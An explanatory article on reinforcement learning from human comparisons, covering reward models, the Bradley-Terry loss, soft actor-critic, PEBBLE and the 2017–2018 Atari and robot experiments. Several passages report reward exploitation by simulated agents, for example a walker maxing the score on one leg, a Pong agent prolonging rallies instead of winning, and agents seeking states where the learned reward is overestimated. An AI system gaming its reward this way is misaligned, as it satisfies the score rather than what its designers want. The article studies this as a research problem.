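# Off-policy reinforcement learning from human preferences with a learned reward model

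## What does an agent need in order to learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a number computed after every action by a formula that a programmer wrote. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a neural network called the reward model. A teacher, usually a person, watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to predict a reward, and the agent trains on the predictions. Off-policy versions let the agent keep learning from everything it did earlier in training, which matters when actions are slow or wear out a machine.

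The method suits tasks that are easy to judge but hard to score with a formula. The standard example is a backflip, since anyone can see whether a simulated robot has done one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff spent two hours writing a formula for it. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height, joint movement and backward drift, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 that don't follow from what a backflip is. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that had learned from a person's comparisons.

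### Why a written reward is hard to get right

A reward has to express what the designer wants and also give the agent something to learn from, and these two demands often conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this trade-off. A bonus given only on completion matches the designer's intention, but an untrained agent may never earn it and so never learn. Partial credit along the way speeds up learning, but an agent can sometimes collect it without doing the task. Behaviour that scores highly without being what the teacher wants is called reward exploitation. In *PEBBLE*, a paper on an off-policy algorithm of that name, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) give the example of a simulated two-legged walker that reached the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg.

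Even experienced practitioners can struggle to set reward weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Five worked without special help and adjusted their weights about 50 times each. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. For five people, those figures imply that one reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly at all. The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences, and agents trained on their rewards averaged 63%. The groups are too small to estimate the gap precisely.

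Language models can now write reward formulas that often outscore human ones, but the score is usually a written reward too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that nine of 67 policies trained on walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two human raters, both of them authors, judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

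People can disagree with a written reward function even when they see its scores. In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true total reward shown above each one. For some kinds of pair, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy.

### Why comparisons, and not scores or demonstrations

A teacher could instead show the agent what to do, but this requires someone who can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that people may be unable to demonstrate behaviour for a robot with many joints and a non-human body. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often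 do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Scoring clips takes less skill than demonstrating the task, but it requires more consistency. A teacher who gives a clumsy early attempt six out of ten must still apply the same standard a thousand clips later. In a comparison, the teacher only has to judge one clip against another. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in robot control.

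The drawback is that each answer carries little information. "The left clip is better" does not show which moment made it better or how much better it is. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model can then credit the wrong feature of the behaviour.

### States, actions and returns

At each moment the agent observes a state *s*, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and takes an action *a*, such as sending motor commands. The environment, simulated or physical, then moves to a new state *s′*. One action and the state that follows make up an environment step, the unit researchers use to count experience. A transition is the record of a step together with its reward *r*. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which here is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

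The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value.

An agent cannot wait for the end of every sequence to find out whether an action was good, so many algorithms learn a Q-function. Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. It learns by moving towards the Bellman target:

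target for Q(s, a) = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the next action, *a′*, discounted by γ. Suppose the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate for the next action is 10. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the network's estimate for the current action is 8, training raises it slightly towards 11.

### Learning from old experience

On-policy algorithms learn only from experience newly gathered by the current policy. They estimate how a small change to that policy would alter its results, and data from a different policy does not measure this effect. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give this as one reason reinforcement learning needs so much data, since common on-policy algorithms need new samples for nearly every update.

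Off-policy algorithms can also learn from what earlier policies did. The Bellman target shows why. That action *a* in state *s* led to *s′* is a fact about the environment, whichever policy chose the action. Only *a′* has to come from the current policy, and the agent can work that out without acting. So it keeps its past transitions in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it, and a single step can contribute to many updates. (Some authors use "offline" loosely for this, among them Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. More strictly, offline learning means working from a fixed set of data with no new experience at all.)

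Off-policy learning also saves training time on physical robots. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 environment steps, about two hours of real time. They also trained a robotic hand to turn a valve in three hours, against 7.4 hours in earlier work with an on-policy algorithm. The walking robot still needed a hand-written reward. It rewarded forward speed, which a motion-capture system had to measure, and the researchers had to add penalties for pitching too far and for tucking the front legs under the body.

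Off-policy training can reuse old data, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as usually less stable than on-policy training. A Q-function trains towards targets that contain its own estimates, so errors can compound.

### Soft actor-critic

The usual off-policy learner in this field is soft actor-critic, which the same group introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Each update uses a batch of transitions from the buffer. It adjusts the critic, which is the Q-function, to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the Bellman targets. It also adjusts the actor, which is the policy, to make actions with high Q-values more likely in the batch's states. The actor's update doesn't use the rewards directly, so a mistaken reward affects the agent's behaviour only through the critic.

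The word "soft" refers to an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are: it is low if the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given state, and high if many actions are likely. The agent maximises reward plus α times entropy, where α is called the temperature. In the formulas this adds one term. The critic's target becomes

r + γ·[Q(s′, a′) − α·log π(a′|s′)]

and the actor minimises α·log π(a|s) − Q(s, a). The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the extra term pays the agent for sometimes doing what it rarely does. An agent that settles early on one mediocre habit forgoes that payment.

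If every reward doubled, an ordinary agent's best policy would stay the same, but a soft actor-critic agent would become less random unless its temperature α doubled too. This matters for preference learning because the scale of a learned reward can drift as new labels come in. In their later version of the algorithm, Haarnoja and colleagues tuned α automatically during training to hold average entropy near a chosen level. Christiano and colleagues, who used other algorithms, rescaled their predicted rewards to a constant spread.

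The algorithm limits the critic's errors in two further ways. It trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their estimates, which counteracts a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. It also computes targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic, so that the critic's latest fluctuations have little effect on the targets it is trained on.

### What a round produces and uses

Preference-based training uses three kinds of data. Environment samples record which state followed which action. Collecting them takes simulator or robot time, and they never become outdated. Labels are the teacher's answers, each stored with the two clips being compared. They require a person's attention, and the agent keeps them all. The reward model's predictions take almost no compute and can cover every transition in the buffer, including the great majority that no teacher sees. Each refit of the model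 replaces these predictions.

One round uses the three in a fixed order. In PEBBLE, which has soft actor-critic at its core, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the agent stores the transitions in the replay buffer.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the buffer. Each pair is a query to the teacher.
3. The teacher marks one clip as better, or the two as equal. The new labels join all the earlier ones.
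4. The reward model trains on the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the odds of preferring a clip to the difference in total predicted reward.
5. The updated model recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer, a step known as relabelling.
6. The critic and the actor train on batches from the buffer while the policy gathers more experience, until the next set of queries.

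Step 5 is needed because the Bellman target includes the reward. Suppose the refitted model assigns a reward of −1 to the transition whose reward was 2 and whose target was 11. With the same estimate for the next action, the target should be 8, but a critic that used the old reward from the buffer would keep learning towards 11. On-policy learners mostly avoid this problem because they discard old experience, and Christiano and colleagues chose such learners for their robustness to a changing reward.

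Queries come from the agent's own behaviour, and an untrained agent moves erratically, in ways that are hard to rank. Lee and colleagues therefore let their agent explore for a while before sending the teacher any queries.

The teacher does not have to watch the agent all the time. In the 2017 system, the agent acted while a person labelled comparisons and the reward model was fitted to those labels. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. Many experiments replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the queries using a true reward hidden from the agent. This makes large trials inexpensive and gives researchers a score to measure against.

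### Two separate costs

Learning the backflip took about 900 labels, which is less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of robot experience. That much experience is not a problem in a simulator that runs much faster than real time, but a physical robot would have to jump continuously for almost three days.

Researchers distinguish feedback efficiency, which is how well an agent performs for a given number of labels, from sample efficiency, which is how well it performs for a given number of environment steps. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, choosing queries carefully may halve the number of labels an on-policy learner needs while the learner still needs millions of steps. An off-policy learner may need few steps but thousands of labels.

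Which cost matters more depends on the setting. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 of computing per training run, against roughly $36 of labour at the US minimum wage for 5,000 labels. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. Training would cost more with a robot that breaks when it falls, so the balance would be different.

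How much human feedback an agent needs also depends partly on how quickly it learns from experience. Lee and colleagues argue that poor sample efficiency leads to poor feedback efficiency, because a slow learner needs supervision for longer. This argument is convincing when the teacher answers queries throughout training, but weaker when all the labels come early. In that case, however, the reward model must score later behaviour that no teacher has seen.

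## How does a set of comparisons become a reward?

A label records only which of two clips the teacher preferred, but the agent needs a numerical reward for every step. Deriving these rewards from labels requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a teacher tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and does so more reliably as the difference between the totals grows. Nearly all later work, including PEBBLE, makes the same assumption.

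### From labels to rewards

To score a clip of *k* steps, the program adds up the reward model's prediction r̂ for each step:

S = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(sₖ, aₖ)

There is no discount factor, so it makes no difference when in the clip something good happens. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns two such sums into a probability:

P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

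Here P₁ is the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip, and P₂ = 1 − P₁. P₁ depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives 99%.

The program stores each label as a pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂). It is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the teacher could not compare at all. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

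loss = −μ₁·log P₁ − μ₂·log P₂

This amounts to finding the rewards under which the teacher's actual answers are most probable.

Suppose the two clips have predicted sums of 1.2 and 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so P₁ is 0.668. If the teacher prefers the first clip, the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403. If the teacher prefers the second, the loss is 1.103. A tie gives a loss of 0.753, which would fall to its minimum of 0.693 if the predicted sums were equal.

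The derivative of the loss with respect to each step's reward is P₁ − μ₁ in the first clip and −(P₁ − μ₁) in the second. If the teacher prefers the first clip, the derivative for its steps is 0.668 − 1 = −0.332, so training raises every reward in the first clip and lowers every reward in the second. With 25-step clips, changing each reward by 0.01 × 0.332 would widen the gap from 0.7 to 0.866 and raise P₁ from 0.668 to 0.704. If the teacher prefers the second clip, the derivative for the first clip's steps is 0.668, so training changes the rewards in the opposite direction and about twice as strongly.

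Training changes the predicted reward of every step in a clip by the same amount, including steps that had nothing to do with the teacher's choice. The network can still learn to tell these steps apart from the ones that mattered, because similar states share its weights. If a stumble appears in many losing clips, training repeatedly lowers its predicted reward. Ordinary standing appears in both winning and losing clips, so the increases and decreases in its predicted reward roughly cancel.

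### What the labels leave undetermined

Even with unlimited labels, several different reward functions can fit the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all of these reward functions lead to the same best policies. Whether they do depends on how the reward functions differ.

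Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted probabilities when both clips have the same length. Adding 2, for example, adds 50 to the sum of each 25-step clip, and the additions cancel. The constant also doesn't change which policy is best if every attempt at the task lasts equally long. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can reverse the goal of a task that ends on success. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a target, the best policy is to reach it as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes each step's reward 1, so the best policy is to never reach it. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why researchers so often give every attempt a fixed length.

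Noisy labels show how large the gap is between two clips' summed rewards. If people choose the first clip 66.8% of the time, the gap is 0.7. Labels from a teacher who always picks the clip with the higher sum don't show the size of the gap. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards keeps the rankings the same and lowers the loss further, so the rewards can grow without limit.

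Noise-free labels can also hide the relative sizes of rewards. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. A teacher who compares outcomes will always rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. The labels are therefore the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worthwhile only if the win is worth more than 10.

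A comparison depends on the total reward of each clip, so it can't show how that total is divided among the steps. A reward of 3 on one step and 0 on two others gives the same sum as a reward of 1 on each of the three. Only other clips that contain some of those steps but not the rest can show which division is right. Single-step clips would remove the ambiguity, but they are hard to judge. Lee and colleagues found that longer clips worked better than single steps on a four-legged walking task, which they attributed to the extra context.

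The labels do not fix the constant, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero as well as rescaling them. In two of their tasks, Muslimani and colleagues bounded the network's output, which limits the scale but does not fix the constant. Their final layer keeps each reward between −1 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, however often the program refits the model.

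### Coping with few labels and wrong ones

A network trained on a few hundred labels can memorise them. Christiano and colleagues therefore held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, to check each network on labels it had not seen. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

They also trained several networks, an arrangement called an ensemble, each on a different random resample of the labels. The final reward is the average of their predictions. Each network has its own arbitrary constant and scale, so the program normalises each one before averaging. Otherwise the network with the largest outputs would dominate. PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three. (Disagreement within the ensemble can also help choose which clips to ask about.)

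The third addition accounts for mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula makes errors vanishingly rare as the gap between clips grows, but a person can press the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which changes the probability to 0.9·P₁ + 0.05. In the worked example, this only lowers it from 0.668 to 0.651. When a label contradicts a gap of 10, though, the adjustment cuts the loss from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the reward less.

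### Do people judge by summed reward?

Knox and colleagues question the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher summed reward, using two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall and loses some reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, though most people would probably prefer the second.

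They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V\*(*s*) be the return the best policy would get from state *s*, and Q\*(*s*, *a*) the return from taking action *a* and then following the best policy. The regret of a step is V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A clip's regret is the total over its steps, and the preference formula uses minus this total in place of summed reward. Without randomness or discounting, it simplifies to

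regret = V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end))

The regret formula therefore takes into account where a clip leaves the agent. Suppose each move on a grid has a reward of −1. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both sum to −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the moves towards the goal.

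To test this, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with the rewards explained as dollar amounts. Fifty people provided 1,812 usable labels. The average loss on held-out labels was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. At those losses, the typical probability given to the person's actual answer is 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

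The choice of formula mattered less for the resulting behaviour when there were enough labels. With about 180 labels or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret formula succeeded more often.

Regret is also harder to use. It requires V\* and Q\* for a reward that is still changing, so the program has to estimate them again after each update. Knox and colleagues did this by reusing a stored set of policies, on a small grid with a simple linear reward. A robot with a neural reward model would be a much harder case. (Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by training a policy directly from the labels.)

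How people choose also depends on their instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught one group of ten people to calculate summed reward and another ten to calculate regret. Each group's labels moved towards the formula it had learned. When people learned a formula in one game and then labelled clips from another, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring.

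Participants in both studies learned the true reward values before they compared any clips. Someone judging a robot by eye does not have these values, so it is uncertain how far the advantage of regret extends to ordinary teaching.

### Why the simple formula can work anyway

A reward model that assumes people compare segments by summed reward may still produce a useful reward when that assumption is a poor description of human judgement. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if people actually judge by regret, the network learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is minus the regret of each step. The exact optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others. The highest possible return is then 0, and the agent achieves it by always taking a best action, so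 the best policies are the same as under the true reward.

Replacing the true reward with the optimal advantage is a case of potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues define as adding γ·Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to each step's reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. Here, Φ is V\*. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Using the optimal advantage can even make learning easier, because a mistake lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. In simulations on small grids, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

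The argument requires the best action to score exactly 0, which the undetermined constant can prevent. If the estimates are slightly too high, the agent may collect a positive total each time it walks in a circle. Without discounting, it will then circle forever. If every circle has a negative total, it will end the task even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best circle's total predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those 75.

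A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task, with extra steps that earn zero reward. This moves the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that their results don't justify trusting the summed-reward formula blindly. The risk is greatest for tasks that can end early, and fixed-length walking tasks largely avoid it.

### Giving some moments more weight

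Both formulas count every step of a clip equally. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue that people are influenced by striking moments and that earlier events affect how they see later ones. Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. One part processes the clip in order and gives each step a reward that can depend on everything before it. Another part uses the whole clip to give each step a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum of the rewards replaces S in the Bradley-Terry formula. During training, the agent receives the unweighted rewards.

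Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, using 100 to 1,000 queries per dataset, and trained agents on stored data. The table gives average success rates for the robot arm and average scores scaled against expert performance for the other tasks.

| Tasks | Standard reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
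| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The maze results are the most convincing. Most of the advantage in hopping and walking comes from one hopping dataset, where the standard model scored 12 and Preference Transformer scored 85. On each of the two walking datasets, the two models scored within two points of each other.

In the maze clips that Kim and colleagues examined, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. They also used 300 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. The standard model failed at this, as one would expect, because a single state does not show how many rotations the robot has already done.

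The gains may not come from modelling human preferences more accurately, because Preference Transformer also performed strongly with a simulated teacher that summed rewards with equal weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gives the agent a reward that is easier to learn from. But it complicates off-policy learning, because relabelling a stored transition would require the transitions that came before it.

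### A different training objective

One can also keep the summed reward and change the loss. The score that helped practitioners tune their Lunar Lander weights is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the reward agrees with the person, minus the number on which it disagrees, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 to 1. An exact count of agreements gives no gradient to follow, so Muslimani and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

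loss = 1 − average of y·tanh(α·(S₁ − S₂))

Here *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first clip and −1 if they prefer the second, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to a gap. In the worked example, with α = 1, the loss is 0.396 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.604 if they prefer the second.

The Soft-TAC loss never exceeds 2, and it flattens out when the predicted rewards strongly contradict the label. If a label contradicts a predicted reward gap of 10, the cross-entropy gradient is close to its maximum size of 1, while the Soft-TAC gradient is close to zero. This helps when the label is wrong. In a toy problem with four correct labels and one wrong one, the wrong label kept cancelling progress under cross-entropy but soon stopped affecting training with Soft-TAC.

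Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels do not change the best solution as long as each pair's chance of a wrong label is below 50%. The proof assumes that some reward in the model's range fits all the correct labels, and it applies in the limit as α grows towards infinity, whereas the experiments used α = 1. In the limit, the loss counts only agreements with the labels, so it cannot recover the relative sizes of rewards, which is the problem in the gambling example.

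On standard tasks, the evidence for Soft-TAC over cross-entropy is suggestive at best. Agents landed on the pad in 70% of Lunar Lander attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but with ten training runs each, the difference was not statistically significant. The differences on two simulated robot tasks were not significant either. The comparison used plain cross-entropy, without the 10% allowance for random answers. That allowance cuts the push from the contradictory label above to less than 0.001, so it may provide much of the same protection as Soft-TAC.

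Soft-TAC did clearly better than cross-entropy in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferred clip was always the one with the faster lap. The reward model learned only the weight on progress along the track, while the rest of the reward stayed fixed. The learned weight was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy. Lap times averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 278 with cross-entropy, and 276 with the game's usual weight of 1. Scale mattered here because it determined how much progress counted relative to the rest of the reward.

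## What did the first large experiments show?

Researchers had trained agents on people's comparisons before 2017, but only on small problems. The closest earlier work, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, used machines with four degrees of freedom or small sets of discrete states. Its rewards were weighted sums of hand-chosen features, and people compared whole attempts at the task. Christiano's group used neural networks and had people compare clips of one to two seconds. They trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as agents that played Atari games, old video games that researchers use as a standard test. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but used less than ten times as much human time.

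### Training and labelling in parallel

The 2017 system trains the agent, collects labels and fits the reward model in three processes that run at the same time. New clips go to the person, new labels go to the reward model, and the updated reward model goes back to the agent. No process waits for another, so the reward can change at any point in the agent's training.

This is why Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy learners. They used policy-gradient algorithms, which directly adjust the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Others had already used such algorithms successfully with changing rewards. The 2017 experiments did not include an off-policy learner for comparison. The algorithm used for the robots limits how far each update can move the policy, and it relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. The limit may not be enough when the reward changes,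 so the researchers tuned an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

They also spread the labels unevenly over training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for clips from an untrained policy. After that, the rate of labelling fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after two million steps. The reward model needs enough early labels to guide the agent at the start, and later ones to cover behaviour the agent has only just learned. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that older labels would not outweigh newer ones.

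An environment can reveal the task even without a reward. For example, standard robot simulations stop when the robot falls over, so the agent can infer something about falling. Christiano's group removed these early endings and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

### How well the agents did

Most of the teachers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and chose the clip in which better things happened, based only on what they could see. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. They spent 3 to 5 seconds on an average query and between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a whole task. Christiano and colleagues also ran each task with a simulated teacher and with the true reward.

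On the eight robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward but was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the simulated teacher, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets guidance earlier.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot, which learned considerably better from human labels. The instructions had told the contractors to prefer a robot standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint.

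The seven Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and the agents trained for 50 million steps. With 3,300 labels from the simulated teacher, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward in the table-tennis game Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched agents trained on the true reward. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

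In Enduro, a car race, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a point. People rewarded any progress towards the car in front, and the agent they taught beat the one trained on the true reward. In Q\*bert, where a character hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The clips may have been too short and confusing for people to judge. In their own account, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Q\*bert and Breakout.

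These human results come from one training run per task, while the simulated results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. It is therefore hard to know how much of the human advantage in Enduro, or of the failure in Q\*bert, was luck.

The system also learned three behaviours that had no written reward. Besides the backflip, a two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. These tests are the closest to how someone would use the method in practice. But the researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results by watching, so there is no score to compare with the other tasks.

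### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using the simulated teacher throughout.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training caused the most striking failure. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. This version had 5,000 labels, nearly as many as the full system's 5,500, so their timing probably mattered much more than their number. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can overestimate the reward in such situations, which encourages the agent to seek them out.

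Replacing clips with single frames also did badly on the robot tasks, where matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. A longer clip gives more information per query but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose clips of about the length where this growth began.

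The system normally chose its queries from a pool of ten times as many pairs as it needed, picking those on which the ensemble of reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. The version with a single reward model had to pick at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model.

One test trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons between clips. These totals were perfectly consistent and contained more information than comparisons, but comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

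### An independent reproduction

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). The project took eight months and cost about $850 in computing. His version learned Pong from simulated labels and used human labels to learn to drive level with other cars in Enduro.

In Rahtz's experiments, a single successful run proved little. Even on the simple test task of moving a dot to the middle of a square, settings that had worked the first time succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. An error in rescaling the rewards also blocked progress for a couple of months. The reward model still predicted labels accurately during that time, which shows that accurate prediction isn't enough to train an agent.

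According to the notes published with Rahtz's code, a person training the reward model in Enduro ends up labelling clips that cover nearly every position of the car on the track. The reward model may have memorised these positions, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well it would judge new situations.

### A replay buffer without rewards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced the on-policy learner with a deep Q-network, an off-policy algorithm that learns a Q-function and has no separate policy network. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a small share of random actions. Finding that action is practical because an Atari controller has only 18 actions.

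The replay buffer held up to a million of the agent's transitions, and none of them included a reward. Each recorded what the agent saw, what it did, what it saw next and the discount factor. After every four steps, the agent drew a batch of 32 transitions and the current reward model computed their rewards on the spot. Those rewards went into the Bellman targets and the agent never saved them. (PEBBLE does store rewards, and rewrites them after each refit.)

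The reward model was trained further on the growing set of labels every 100,000 steps, so a full buffer contained experience collected under ten versions of it. If the agent had stored each reward at the time it acted, a single batch could have mixed rewards from ten different versions.

An old reward model could still affect which transitions the agent trained on, though not the rewards it learned from. The agent drew a transition more often if its Q-value had been far from the target, and it updated this priority only when it drew the transition again.

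### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues also wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random produces clips that look alike, so the teacher has little to choose between. The teacher also conveys only a few hundred bits per hour through comparisons. To address these weaknesses, they started with recordings of an expert game tester.

The agent first learned to imitate the tester's recordings, which then stayed in the replay buffer permanently. An extra term in the loss kept the Q-value of the tester's action above those of the alternatives. In some runs, the program also generated preference labels without human input by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the tester and marking the tester's as better.

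The experiment covered nine games. Six were from the 2017 study, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. Each run lasted 50 million steps, divided into 500 rounds of 100,000. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The program picked clips at random because using an ensemble had not improved results and had slowed the reward model's updates.

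Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed agents trained only by imitation in most games (seven of nine according to the paper's abstract, all but Private Eye according to its results section). Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was hard. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels they had. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels alone. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the tester who provided them was not very good at the game.

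That last point also affects the claim of "superhuman" performance on Pong and Enduro, because the comparison is with this tester, who lost at Pong by an average of 8 points.

The agents compared less well with the same algorithm trained on the true reward. They scored 35,000 against 106,000 in Hero, and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest, a submarine game. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for air. The penalty for ending the game was small, and staying underwater gave it more time to shoot. But the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in Pong, by 19 points to 11, and in Private Eye, by 52,000 to 42,500.

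Ibarz's group also compared their off-policy agent with the 2017 one, leaving out the demonstrations. These are scores with a simulated teacher:

| Game | Off-policy, 3,400 labels | On-policy, 3,300 labels | Off-policy, 6,800 labels | On-policy, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
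| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
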